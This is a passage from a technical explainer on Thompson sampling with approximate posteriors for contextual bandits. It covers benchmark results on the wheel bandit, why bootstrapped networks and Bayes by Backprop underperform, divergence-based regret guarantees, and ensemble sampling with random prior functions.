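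Dropout improved a lot with tuning, but the gain may not come from exploration, because dropout also changes how well a network trains. Riquelme and colleagues regret not including a network that used dropout only in training.

Neural Linear took 1.4 to 2.4 times as long to run as the greedy network, depending on the dataset. Ten bootstrapped networks took about ten times as long.

### The wheel bandit

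Some of these tasks need little exploration, so Riquelme and colleagues designed an artificial task in which they could control how much is needed. The context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. Action 1 earns 1.2 on average wherever the point lies. Each of the other four actions is assigned a different quarter of the disc, and earns an average of 50 if the point lies in that quarter and further than δ from the centre, and 1.0 otherwise. The noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

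The inner circle covers a fraction δ² of the disc, so the share of contexts with a large reward is 1 − δ². This is 75% for δ = 0.5 but only 2% for δ = 0.99. In those contexts, only one of the five actions yields the large reward. At δ = 0.99, an action chosen at random therefore yields it about once in 250 rounds.

A learner that stops exploring too early settles on action 1 and loses 48.8 in reward in every valuable context. The table compares the regret from this failure, calculated from the reward values, with the regrets measured for the guessed settings. All regrets in the table are percentages of the regret from random choice.

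| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable contexts | 75% | 51% | 19% | 9.75% | 1.99% |
| Always action 1 (calculated) | 124 | 124 | 122 | 120 | 104 |
| Neural Linear | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 52.6 |
| Exact linear posterior | 1.6 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 57.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 5.2 | 27.3 | 73.3 | 85.4 | 101.4 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 5.9 | 28.5 | 90.6 | 102.6 | 101.8 |
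| Bayes by Backprop | 8.4 | 19.5 | 74.7 | 102.4 | 102.9 |
| Greedy network | 25.1 | 44.9 | 89.9 | 104.7 | 104.2 |
| Dropout | 43.8 | 60.6 | 101.1 | 108.2 | 104.3 |

At δ = 0.95, Neural Linear and the exact linear posterior had about a tenth of the regret of random choice, while most of the other network methods did no better than random. At δ = 0.99, nearly all of those methods performed about the same as always choosing action 1.

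A linear model does well on the wheel even though it can't represent the circle. A learner that knows only which action belongs to which quarter, and uses that action everywhere in the quarter, gets all the large rewards and loses just 0.2 per round inside the circle. At δ = 0.95, its regret is less than 5% of that of random choice. The wheel therefore tests exploration much more than it tests the network's ability to learn complicated functions.

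### Why the bootstrapped networks got stuck

Like bagging in the Bake-off, the bootstrap normally trains several models on different samples of the data. In each round, it uses one model picked at random. With the guessed settings, however, all ten networks trained on the full data, so they differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training batches.

The three initial trials of each action rarely find a large reward when δ is high. All twelve trials of actions 2 to 5 miss it in 8% of runs at δ = 0.5 and in 94% at δ = 0.99. After such a miss, all ten networks are trained on data in which action 1 earns 1.2 and the others earn 1.0. If they all rank action 1 first, the learner chooses it whichever network it picks in a round. It then collects more data on action 1, which does nothing to make the networks' rankings differ. Riquelme and colleagues suggest this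 as the likely explanation.

Even if the network happens to try an action that earns a high reward, that reward may have little effect on its predictions. After 10,000 rounds, a given past round appears in a batch of 512 about 5% of the time, or about once in a session of 20 training steps. The network may need many more than 20 steps before it predicts a high reward in similar contexts. A linear regression uses the reward in full at once. If an action has earned 50, 1 and 1 in three trials, a regression with only a constant term and λ = 0.25 predicts 16.

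Adding more networks doesn't solve the problem if their predictions are all similar. In Riquelme and colleagues' benchmark, an automatic search selected two networks for Mushroom and three for Statlog. *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) instead adds a training term that pushes the networks' predictions apart. On the wheel, this method's regret, averaged over ten runs, was less than a fifth of the bootstrap's and less than a seventh of Bayes by Backprop's. On Mushroom, where differences between the networks' predictions matter less, the ordinary bootstrap did better.

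### Why Bayes by Backprop did badly

Bayes by Backprop assumes independent weights, and its gradient descent may stop well short of the best solution. In a network, it is hard to tell which of these weaknesses causes poor results, because nobody can compute the best independent Gaussians for comparison.

This is possible in a linear model, where the best independent Gaussians have means μ and precisions equal to the diagonal of the exact precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Riquelme and colleagues therefore compared three learners with the same linear model: one with the exact posterior, one with the best independent Gaussians, and one that searched for those Gaussians with Bayes by Backprop. They tested them on a simulated linear bandit and on Statlog, with different amounts of training.

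The regret of Bayes by Backprop fell steadily with more training but never got as low as that of the exact independent solution. Stopping the optimisation early raised regret far more than assuming independence did, as measured by the difference in regret between the exact independent solution and the exact posterior.

The appendix also reports a comparison on six datasets in which Bayes by Backprop trained very heavily. It took 10,000 steps in its first training session, falling to 100 over the next hundred sessions. The regrets below are for linear models that all assume a noise standard deviation of 0.5, again as percentages of the regret of random choice.

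| Linear posterior | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6.6 | 7.6 | 34.4 | 7.4 | 59.3 | 79.2 |
| Diagonal precision | 8.0 | 7.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 58.8 | 79.8 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 10.2 | 7.6 | 34.7 | 5.0 | 59.0 | 79.9 |
| Diagonal covariance | 17.4 | 51.3 | 95.6 | 9.8 | 59.1 | 99.7 |

With this much training, Bayes by Backprop came within half a percentage point of the exact independent solution (the "diagonal precision" row) on five of the six datasets. The gap on Mushroom is within the margin of error. Assuming independence hurt performance only slightly compared with using the exact posterior, and it improved performance on Financial.

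The same training schedule was not enough for the network. With guessed settings, Bayes by Backprop had a regret of 58% on Covertype, twice that of the greedy network. In ordinary prediction, such a model can be trained once, for as long as it takes, but in the bandit the target changes with every new reward, and on Covertype the learner has to retrain 7,500 times. If the standard deviations are still too large when training stops, the learner acts almost at random, and if they are too small, it can get stuck as a greedy learner can.

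With settings tuned on Mushroom, one version of Bayes by Backprop had a regret of 25.29% on Statlog, with almost no variation between runs. A learner would get roughly the same regret by always choosing the most common state of the shuttle.

The diagnosis is convincing for linear models, but less certain for networks. Weights in successive layers multiply each other, so ignoring their dependence may do more harm than in a linear regression. The assumed noise level also matters. The version tuned on Statlog assumed much less noise, and its regret on Covertype fell from 58% to 38.5%.

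### Diagonal precision and diagonal covariance

In the last row of the table, the learner computes the exact covariance matrix and then sets every off-diagonal entry to zero. This also gives independent Gaussians, and each weight keeps its exact standard deviation. Yet on Covertype and Adult, this method did barely better than choosing at random.

The two approximations minimise different versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of its arguments. If p is the exact posterior and q the approximation, a diagonal precision matrix minimises KL[q ‖ p], which Bayes by Backprop also tries to minimise, and a diagonal covariance matrix minimises KL[p ‖ q].

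An extreme case explains why this matters so much. Suppose d features always occur together, so every context is a list of d ones. The data then determine the sum of the d weights but say nothing about how the sum divides among them. Each weight is very uncertain, but the errors cancel in the prediction. With noise of variance 1 and a prior precision of λ, the variance of the predicted reward after n trials is:

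- d/(λ + nd), or about 1/n, for the exact posterior
- d/(λ + n), or about d/n, with a diagonal precision matrix
- about (d − 1)/λ with a diagonal covariance matrix, once n is large.

The diagonal precision matrix makes the variance up to d times too large here, but the variance still shrinks as data accumulate. With the diagonal covariance matrix, it stops shrinking because the errors in the sampled weights no longer cancel. For d = 30, λ = 1 and 1,000 trials, the standard deviation is 0.03 under the exact posterior, 0.17 with the diagonal precision matrix and 5.4 with the diagonal covariance matrix. A learner using the diagonal covariance matrix would continue to choose almost at random among actions it has tried a thousand times.

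Real features overlap less than this, but the effect grows with the number of features. In simulations with 20 actions, Riquelme and colleagues found that the diagonal covariance matrix produced much higher regret with 30 features than with 15. The diagonal precision matrix did better than the exact posterior. On the wheel, where the two coordinates of the context are uncorrelated, the two approximations performed about equally well.

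The diagonal precision matrix has the opposite weakness. In an unusual context, where features that normally occur together appear separately, the prediction depends on differences between their weights that the data did not determine. The draws then vary too little, and the learner explores less than it should. This seems to have done little harm on these datasets, perhaps because such contexts were too rare or too unimportant to matter. How such errors build up as the learner collects its own data is a separate question, and a small error in each weight clearly does not guarantee low regret.

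### Exploration from gradient noise

The greedy network had no posterior and took no random actions, yet it did respectably on most of the real datasets. Riquelme and colleagues attribute this partly to stochastic gradient descent. Each training step uses a random batch, so each training session changes the weights, and therefore the predictions, partly at random. If two actions are nearly tied, a small change can reverse their order, and the learner then tries the other action until the next session, 20 rounds later.

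The epsilon-greedy entries support this explanation because they took almost no random actions and still beat most of the approximate posteriors. With guessed settings, ε started at 0.01 and shrank by a factor of 0.999 after each round, which gives about ten random actions over a whole run. The version tuned on Mushroom averaged fewer than one. The epsilon-greedy learners' lead over the network labeled greedy probably owes more to differences in training than to the few random actions. With guessed settings, for example, the greedy network took 100 training steps per session and the epsilon-greedy one took 20.

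This noise is a poor substitute for a posterior draw because its size depends on the learning rate and the batches, not on how often the learner has tried an action. In several of the greedy entries, the learning rate fell over time, so the noise faded even if the learner hadn't yet tried every action worth trying. The noise also can't be relied on to find a large reward for which the data contain no evidence. On the wheel, the greedy network did four times better than random choice at δ = 0.5, but no better at δ = 0.95.

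One entry tries to turn the noise into a proper posterior by choosing the learning rate so that the random movement of the weights matches the posterior's spread. Its three versions had the three lowest regrets on Covertype, at 22% to 23%, but their regrets on Financial were among the highest, at 46% to 88%.

### Limits of the benchmark

The real datasets are a weak test of exploration. On four of the eight (Financial, Jester, Census and Song), a purely greedy linear learner had lower regret than the same model with an exact posterior, and on Census and Song it had the lowest regret of all 53 entries. The larger collection that Bietti and colleagues used had the same weakness. Bastani and colleagues cite the Bietti study as showing that greedy choice beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

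Some of the tasks also leave little to learn. On Song, the best entry still had 85% of the regret of random choice. On Statlog, one action is right about 80% of the time. Financial lasts only 3,713 rounds, and its rewards are linear by design, which favors linear models.

The mean ranks also need careful interpretation because they depend on which methods were included. Of the 53 entries, 21 were linear, and on Jester all 21 beat every network. The best network could therefore rank no higher than 22nd there, even though it trailed the worst linear model by only 0.04 percentage points. With fewer linear variants in the benchmark, the gap in mean rank between the exact linear posterior and Neural Linear would have been smaller.

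Tuning changed the results as much as the choice of method did. Dropout's mean rank went from 30.5 to 20.3 when Riquelme and colleagues tuned it on Mushroom. On Statlog, the regret of Bayes by Backprop was 12.6%, 25.3% or 1.9% depending on the settings, with the lowest from the version tuned on Statlog itself. Neural Linear's results varied less with tuning on the real datasets, but on the wheel at δ = 0.9, its regret was about 4% with guessed settings or those tuned on Mushroom, and 22% with those tuned on Statlog.

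The length of the run also matters. Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Thompson Sampling via Local Uncertainty*, reran the original code for three of the methods on seven of the real datasets and the wheel. They report running times for 2,000 steps, far fewer than in the original runs. Neural Linear and Bayes by Backprop tied with a mean rank of 4.75 out of 7, behind the exact linear posterior at 3.75. Wang and Zhou suggest that Neural Linear had trained too little to learn good features. Its regret on Statlog supports this explanation, at 14% of that of random choice over the whole run but only 3% over the last 500 rounds. A website with little traffic might never run long enough to benefit from Neural Linear.

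All the contexts are short lists of numbers, and the network is tiny by current standards. The benchmark therefore gives no direct evidence about images, text or large pretrained models, where the last layer may have thousands of features and retraining every 20 rounds would take far too much computation. Researchers still use these tasks. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) includes six of the eight datasets, and *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) uses the wheel with δ = 0.95. In the newer wheel, action 1 earns the same 1.0 as the other actions inside the circle. This removes the small advantage that drew learners to action 1 in the original, so regrets on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

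## How errors in the posterior turn into regret

In a bandit, the learner uses the approximate posterior to choose an action, adds the reward to its data, and computes the next approximate posterior from that data. An error in one round can therefore affect the data in every later round. In ordinary prediction, a poor approximate posterior gives poor predictions but doesn't change the data.

### The feedback loop

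Because of this loop, an approximation can be close to the exact posterior for the data collected with it and still lead to bad choices. Riquelme and colleagues describe a learner that gets stuck on one inferior action. After many rounds, its approximate posterior and the exact posterior for the same data are similar for that action, because the learner has taken it so many times. For the other actions, both are still close to the prior. The two distributions are therefore close even though the regret is already very large.

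Riquelme and colleagues illustrated the loop with a linear bandit that had six actions and 20 features. After 500 rounds, two independent runs with the exact posterior had reached similar conclusions, except about actions that were best in only a few contexts. A learner that sampled from an approximate posterior with a diagonal covariance matrix ended up much further from the exact posterior. When they instead computed the diagonal approximation from the data that the exact learner had collected, it matched the exact posterior as well as a diagonal matrix can, so much of the disagreement had come from the data that the diagonal learner had collected.

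A short calculation in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) locates the problem. Let f be the true expected reward, g the sampled model, a* the best action and a the chosen one. The regret of the round is

f(a*) − f(a) = [f(a*) − g(a*)] + [g(a*) − g(a)] + [g(a) − f(a)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because a is the best action under g. With an exact posterior, f(a*) and g(a) have the same distribution given the data, so the first two brackets cancel on average and only the last contributes to the expected regret. The last bracket is the model's error on the action the learner has just chosen, and the reward from that action helps to correct it. With an approximate posterior, the first bracket matters too. It is the model's error on the best action, which the learner may never try.

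### The α-divergence

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether regret stays sublinear if the approximation is always close to the exact posterior. They studied bandits without contexts and measured closeness by the α-divergence. For an exact posterior with density p and an approximation with density q, it is

D_α(p, q) = (1 − ∫ p(θ)^α q(θ)^(1−α) dθ) / (α(1 − α)).

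The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. The formula would divide by zero at α = 0 and α = 1, so the divergence is defined there as the formula's limit. The limit is KL[q ‖ p] at α = 0, which Bayes by Backprop tries to minimise, and KL[p ‖ q] at α = 1.

The choice of α determines which errors count as large. Suppose the exact posterior gives an action some probability of being the best of two, and the approximation gives it another:

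| Exact probability | Approximate probability | Divergence at α = 0 | Divergence at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | infinite |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | 2.44 | 0.11 |

At α = 0, the divergence penalizes an approximation only slightly for ruling out a plausible action, but increasingly for choosing an action that the exact posterior has ruled out. At α = 1, the reverse is true. The table compares choice probabilities, while approximation methods usually work with model parameters. Phan and colleagues proved that the divergence between the choice probabilities is never larger than the divergence between the full distributions.

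### A simulation with two actions

Their simulation has two actions with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.2. The prior wrongly favors action 2, with means of 0.1 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. In each round, the learner computes the exact posterior for its data, then multiplies the spread by 4.5 or by 0.3 before drawing a sample.

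The effect on exploration follows from the normal distribution. The last column is for a learner that has tried only action 2 and now knows its mean reward.

| Spread of the draws | Chance of action 1 in the first round | Chance of action 1 once action 2 is known |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 13% | 21% |
| × 4.5 | 40% | 43% |
| × 0.3 | 0.008% | 0.4% |

With narrow draws, the learner needs about 260 rounds on average to try action 1, but each run lasted only 100 rounds. With wide draws, it soon finds the better action but keeps trying the worse one, as if it had only about a twentieth of its data. Averaged over 1,000 runs, both versions had higher regret than exact Thompson sampling.

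Phan and colleagues then separated the effect of bad choices from the effect of bad data. In one test, they applied the approximate draw to a posterior built from data that exact Thompson sampling had collected. In the other, they applied the exact draw to data that the approximate learner had collected. Data from exact Thompson sampling greatly reduced the regret of narrow draws, and exact draws based on the narrow learner's data did nearly as badly as narrow draws. Narrow draws thus increased regret through the feedback loop between choices and data. Swapping the data made no difference for wide draws, which increased regret through bad choices alone.

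Neither error has to cause linear regret. The wide draws still narrow as data accumulate. With the narrow draws, the chance of trying action 1 is 0.4%, and it doesn't fall while that action remains untried.

### How a small constant error causes linear regret

Phan and colleagues proved that some other approximations lead to linear regret even though their divergence from the true posterior is arbitrarily small in every round. They constructed one example that explores too much and another that explores too little. Both examples have two actions, and action 1 is better.

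The learner can explore too much for any α above 0. Suppose the approximation divides the exact posterior's density by some r > 1 wherever action 1 is better, and moves the removed probability to models under which action 2 is better. The learner then chooses action 1 with probability at most 1/r, however much probability the exact posterior gives to action 1 being better. At α = 1, the divergence is at most ln r. With r = 1.01, that is about 0.01, and the learner chooses action 2 in at least about 1% of rounds. If the success rates are 0.6 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2, this loses about 1,000 successes over a million rounds. More data can't prevent the loss, because the approximation distorts even a posterior that has identified the better action.

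An approximate posterior can cause too little exploration for any α below 1. Suppose the approximation removes every model under which action 1 is better and rescales the rest, so that the learner always chooses action 2. Phan and colleagues assume a prior in which the difference between the two rewards is independent of the reward of action 2, so trials of action 2 give no information about which action is better. If the prior probability that action 2 is better is z, the exact posterior keeps giving it probability z forever. The divergence at α = 0 therefore stays at ln(1/z) in every round, which is about 0.01 for z = 0.99. The learner never corrects the error because it never tries action 1.

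An approximation with a smaller divergence can have higher regret. In the simulation above, the draws with 0.3 times the right spread have a divergence of 1.5 at α = 0. An approximation that deleted every model favoring action 1 would have a divergence of 0.24 once action 2 was known. It would never try action 1 and so would have linear regret, whereas the narrow draws eventually lead the learner to try it.

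The worst cases that Phan and colleagues built for the proof do not predict how dropout or Bayes by Backprop will perform on a real problem. Phan and colleagues stress that low regret remains possible, but that a small divergence alone does not guarantee it.

The width of the posterior is also a poor guide to regret. *Bandits via Additive Quantized Representations* (2026) uses an approximation that ignores the dependence between blocks of parameters, which makes the posterior too narrow. Narrower valid intervals imply lower regret for upper confidence bound rules, but the regret of Thompson sampling can rise or fall as the posterior narrows. The paper's regret bound therefore does not cover the version that samples from this approximation.

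A bad prior can cause the same problem even if the learner computes its posterior exactly. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), the average regret per round may never shrink to zero if the prior puts too little probability on the best action being optimal. Standard guarantees for a fixed problem avoid this by assuming a spread-out prior.

### Adding a few random actions

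To remedy this, Phan and colleagues add a little epsilon-greedy exploration to Thompson sampling. In round t, the learner chooses an action uniformly at random with probability pₜ and uses the approximate posterior otherwise. The probability must shrink to zero, but its sum over all rounds must be infinite. Setting pₜ to 1/t meets both conditions and gives an average of about 14 random actions in the first million rounds. A rate of 1/t² shrinks too fast, giving fewer than two random actions on average however long the learner runs.

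For any α ≤ 0, they proved that regret is then sublinear, even if the divergence is a large constant. The proof covers independent Gaussian priors with known noise, and also some other standard reward distributions if the parameters are bounded and the prior density is bounded above and away from zero. It has two parts:

1. Since the sum of pₜ is infinite, the learner tries every action infinitely often. The exact posterior probability that the best action is best therefore converges to 1.
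2. The exact posterior probability of every other action converges to 0. For α ≤ 0, the divergence would grow without limit if the approximation kept choosing such an action with a fixed probability. Because the divergence is bounded, that probability must also converge to 0.

The second part can be slow. With two actions and a divergence of at most 1 at α = 0, the approximation may still choose the worse action 9.5% of the time when exact sampling would choose it one time in a million, and 4.3% of the time when exact sampling would choose it one time in a trillion. The theorem guarantees that average regret eventually shrinks to zero but gives no rate.

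For α > 0, adding random actions can't guarantee sublinear regret. Random actions improve the exact posterior, but in the first construction above, sampling from the approximate posterior leads to bad choices even when the exact posterior is nearly certain.

The simulation results are consistent with this. In the two-action problem, taking random actions at a rate of 1/t lowered the regret of the narrow draws but did not help the wide ones. Phan and colleagues also tested a 50-action problem with correlated rewards over 3,000 rounds, where random actions reduced the regret of both a mean-field approximation and a small ensemble of models. The rate there was 50/t, so the first 50 actions were all random, as were about 200 of the later ones, for a total of about 250.

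The theorem covers only bandits without contexts, where all random trials of an action are equally informative. With contexts, a few random actions may all be taken in uninformative contexts. On the wheel bandit with δ = 0.99, 14 random actions would all miss the large reward in about 95% of runs.

### Conditions for sublinear regret in linear bandits

In *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) attributed this remedy's success mostly to the random actions and looked for conditions under which a learner could do without them. For bandits without contexts, they bounded the KL divergence in both directions and proved a regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm ranks actions by a high quantile of the approximate posterior instead of sampling from it.

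Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, extended the idea to Thompson sampling with contexts. They assume the following:

- The expected reward is x·θ*, where x is the feature vector of the action in its context, with length at most 1, and θ* is fixed, with a length below a known limit. The noise has mean zero given the past, and its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.
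- The exact distribution is centred on the regularised least-squares estimate. After rescaling, a draw lies at least one unit above the centre in any given direction with probability at least κ₁ > 0, and very distant draws are rare. A suitably scaled Gaussian qualifies.
- The approximation has a density and the same support as the exact distribution, meaning that it rules out no model that the exact one allows.
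- For some α₁ > 1, some α₂ < 0 and some finite η, both D_α₁(p, q) and D_α₂(p, q) are at most η in every round.

With d features, regret is then at most of order d^(3/2)√T with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as their bound for the exact distribution, and η doesn't have to be small.

Bounding each divergence rules out one of Phan and colleagues' constructions. Bounding D_α₁ prevents the approximation from excluding plausible models. With α₁ = 2, any event that has probability P under the exact distribution has probability at least P²/(1 + 2η) under the approximation, so the learner keeps some chance of drawing a high value for an underrated action. Bounding D_α₂ prevents the learner from drawing implausible models too often. Huang and colleagues also proved that, for any α > 0, bounding D_α alone still permits linear regret.

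The constants can be large. For a Gaussian, κ₁ is 0.159. With α₁ = 2 and η = 1, the guaranteed probability for the approximation is 0.0084. The main term of the regret bound contains 1/κ, so it becomes about 19 times larger. Even with η = 0, the formula gives only 0.025, so some of the increase comes from the proof and not from the approximation.

The "exact" distribution in the theorem is also much wider than an ordinary posterior, by a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds. Its draws are about ten times as spread out with 10 features, 1,000 rounds, noise of standard deviation 1, a 95% guarantee, and a value of 1 for both the regularisation constant and the limit on the length of θ*. The theorem therefore gives little information about most practical learners, which approximate the ordinary posterior.

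The divergence condition is sufficient for low regret but not necessary, because it can fail even when the approximation is harmless. Suppose two features always occur together. With a diagonal precision matrix, the approximate posterior for the difference between their weights keeps narrowing, while the exact posterior for that difference never changes. If the noise and prior variances are 1, D_α₁ becomes infinite after 1/(α₁ − 1) trials, which is 20 trials for α₁ = 1.05. But the difference has no effect on any prediction as long as the features occur together.

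In simulations with 10 actions, 5 to 20 features and up to 1,000 rounds, Huang and colleagues found that a diagonal approximation had about the same regret as the exact method. They drew the features independently of each other, which makes a diagonal approximation more accurate than it would be on most real data.

Another way to get a guarantee is to keep the approximation close enough to the exact posterior. In *VITS*, Clavier, Huix and Durmus (2023) fit a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix by gradient steps, starting each round from the previous solution. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the exact posterior has this form, so the remaining error comes from unfinished optimisation, which was also a major source of error in the 2018 benchmark. For suitable step sizes and numbers of steps, they proved the same d^(3/2)√T rate, assuming a correctly specified linear model, feature vectors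 and true weights of length at most 1, noise tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

The number of steps per round must be of order κ² ln(dT ln T). The factor κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the posterior precision matrix, and it measures how unevenly the data cover different directions. If the contexts are diverse enough, κ stays bounded and the number of steps grows only logarithmically in d and T.

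Clavier and colleagues tested this with 50 actions and 20 features, using only 10 steps per round. A faster variant of their method performed about as well as the exact posterior, even when the contexts varied little. An older method, which approximates the posterior by a mixture of mean-field Gaussians, had high regret that grew linearly in the same setting. The guarantee for their method covers only linear models, although the method is most useful for nonlinear ones.

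### The coupling bound

A more general bound needs no linear model. Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026) proved it in *PFN-TS* for an algorithm that samples predicted rewards, but the main argument uses only the learner's choice probabilities. Let eₜ be the largest possible total variation distance in round t, over all contexts and past data, between the approximate learner's choice probabilities and those of exact Thompson sampling. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. With two actions, if one learner chooses action 1 with probability 31% and the other with probability 32%, the distance is 0.01.

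Let C be a limit on the expected difference between the mean rewards of any two actions, given any past data. The bound is

E[R_approx(T)] ≤ E[R_exact(T)] + C × Σ (T − t + 1) eₜ, summed over t = 1, …, T.

Both regrets are averages over problems drawn from the prior. The proof imagines the two learners running side by side on the same problem:

1. Both learners see the same contexts, and they receive the same reward whenever they choose the same action.
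2. While their data are identical, one can link their random choices so that they differ in round t with probability at most eₜ. In the example with 31% and 32%, both learners can use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each chooses action 1 if the number is below its own probability. They differ only if it falls between 0.31 and 0.32.
3. The probability that they have differed at least once by the end of round t is therefore at most e₁ + … + eₜ.
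4. Before the first difference, their regrets are equal. From then on, the data may differ, and the proof allows for an expected extra loss of up to C in every round.
5. The total extra regret is at most C times the sum of e₁ + … + eₜ over all rounds. The error in round t appears in the sum for that round and for every later one, which is T − t + 1 times.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that C = 1, and the error is 0.01 in each of 1,000 rounds. The extra regret is then at most

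0.01 × (1,000 + 999 + … + 1) = 0.01 × 500,500 = 5,005.

No learner can lose more than 1,000 in 1,000 rounds, so the bound gives no information. It is this large mainly because it allows for the possibility that a single different choice leads to data that ruin all later decisions. Making a different choice in 1% of rounds directly adds at most 10 to the regret. Adding up the probabilities in step 3 matters less, since the total is still 901 if one uses 1 − 0.99ᵗ for the chance of a difference by round t.

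The bound is useful only if the errors shrink. If eₜ = 0.01/t, the extra regret is at most 65 over 1,000 rounds and about 134,000 over a million, which is a larger share of the maximum possible loss. Early errors cause this growth, because an error of 0.01 in the first round alone adds 0.01 × T to the bound. A sublinear bound therefore requires even the first errors to be smaller in longer runs. This is very pessimistic, since a learner can normally recover from one unusual choice in the first round.

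Tan and colleagues also bounded eₜ for their algorithm, which draws each action's reward from a separate Gaussian. Even with two actions and an exact posterior that is also Gaussian, their formula guarantees an error of 0.01 only under tight conditions. If the means are right, the variances must be within about 2% of the correct values. If the variances are right, the means must be within about 1.4% of a posterior standard deviation. The posterior narrows as data accumulate, so the predicted means must become more accurate at least as quickly to keep the error constant.

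## Ensembles and epinets

An ensemble is a set of M networks that fit the same logged data but make different predictions. In each round, the learner picks one network at random and takes the action with that network's highest predicted reward. If the networks are independent draws from the posterior, picking one approximates a posterior draw.

An ensemble imitates Thompson sampling only coarsely because the learner can take only actions that at least one member ranks first. In the earlier example with two actions, the less-tried action has a 31% chance of being the best. On average, about three members of a ten-member ensemble rank it first, but in 2% of such ensembles none do. If an action has only a 1% chance of being the best, 90% of ten-member ensembles have no member that ranks it first. Exact Thompson sampling takes a new draw each round and would try that action about once in 100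 rounds. These ensembles don't try it until new data change a member's ranking, and data about other actions may never do that.

### What makes the members differ

The bootstrap trains each ensemble member on its own sample of the log, made by drawing n rounds with replacement from the original n. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the original rounds, so members disagree most where a prediction depends on a few rounds.

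Resampling can't create outcomes that the log doesn't contain. If an action has failed in all three of its trials, every resampled log shows only failures, and every ensemble member that uses a simple average estimates a success rate of 0. With a uniform prior, the exact posterior is Beta(1, 4), which has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The learner should still try the action sometimes, but the bootstrap estimates have no spread that would lead it to do so.

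Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, avoided this by adding noise to the rewards and to the prior. Each member m starts from its own draw θ̃ₘ from the prior. Whenever a reward rᵢ arrives, each member adds its own random number wᵢₘ, with the same variance τ² as the reward noise, and keeps that number for good. With a prior variance of s² for every weight, the member then minimises

(1/τ²) Σᵢ (rᵢ + wᵢₘ − f(xᵢ, aᵢ; θ))² + (1/s²) ‖θ − θ̃ₘ‖².

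A single action with an unknown mean reward shows why this works. After n trials, the member's estimate is

(Σᵢ (rᵢ + wᵢₘ)/τ² + θ̃ₘ/s²) / (n/τ² + 1/s²).

The added noise contributes n/τ² to the variance of the numerator, and the prior draw contributes 1/s². Dividing their sum by the square of the denominator gives a variance of 1/(n/τ² + 1/s²), which is exactly the posterior variance. With s = 1 and τ = 0.5, the members' estimates after three failures have a standard deviation of 0.28, while the bootstrap estimates are all 0.

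For a linear model with Gaussian noise, Lu and Van Roy proved that the members are independent draws from the exact posterior if the sequence of actions is fixed in advance. In a bandit, however, the actions depend on the members, so one member's noise affects which data the learner collects, and every member trains on those data.

Redrawing all the noise in every round would weaken this dependence, but each round would then need a new random number for every past observation. Over 10,000 rounds, one model would need about 50 million random numbers, compared with 100,000 for ten ensemble members that keep their noise.

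### Fixed prior functions

For networks, Osband and colleagues proposed another source of variety in their 2018 paper on randomised prior functions. Each member's prediction is the sum of two networks,

fₖ(x) + pₖ(x),

where fₖ is trainable and pₖ has random weights that never change. Training fits the sum to the data, so fₖ learns to cancel pₖ at inputs that appear in the log. Elsewhere, nothing forces the two to cancel, and the members continue to disagree.

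In a linear model, adding fixed random weights to the trainable ones is equivalent to the random prior draw in ensemble sampling. If θ̃ₖ holds the fixed weights and v the trainable ones, the prediction uses θ = v + θ̃ₖ, so penalizing ‖v‖² penalizes ‖θ − θ̃ₖ‖². In a deep network, the two methods differ because training can remove the effect of random starting weights where the log has no data.

Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, measured this effect using training points that lay in a ring, with no data in the hole at its centre. A good method should be much more uncertain in the hole than on the ring.

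| Method | Uncertainty in the hole | Uncertainty on the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, random starting weights only | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Bootstrap with prior functions | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The figures measure, in units of information, how much the sampled networks disagree. Prior functions nearly doubled the disagreement in the hole but also raised it on the ring. Bayes by Backprop produced no more uncertainty in the hole than where there was data.

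Vashishtha also ran a version of the wheel bandit, the task on which Riquelme and colleagues' bootstrapped networks got stuck. In this version, 19% of contexts were valuable and there were only 1,500 rounds, so always taking the safe action would give a regret of about 14,000. An ensemble of five networks without prior functions had an average regret of 7,990. A bootstrap with prior functions averaged 4,309, but it used 20 networks, counting the fixed ones, so its size may explain part of the gain. Both averages are also quite uncertain because each method was run only five times.

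The lowest regret, 2,803, came from Vashishtha's own method, which trains a single network on the log plus 20 invented examples with random weights. These examples cover the whole disc, which keeps predictions uncertain in places the learner has rarely visited. Their rewards averaged 1, the same as the safe action, while the other four actions earn nothing in 81% of contexts. This optimism encourages exploration, and the designer has to choose a sensible level of it for each new task.

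### How many members are enough

Lu and Van Roy stated a bound for linear bandits with K actions. If the ensemble has at least

(4K/ε²) ln(4KT/ε³)

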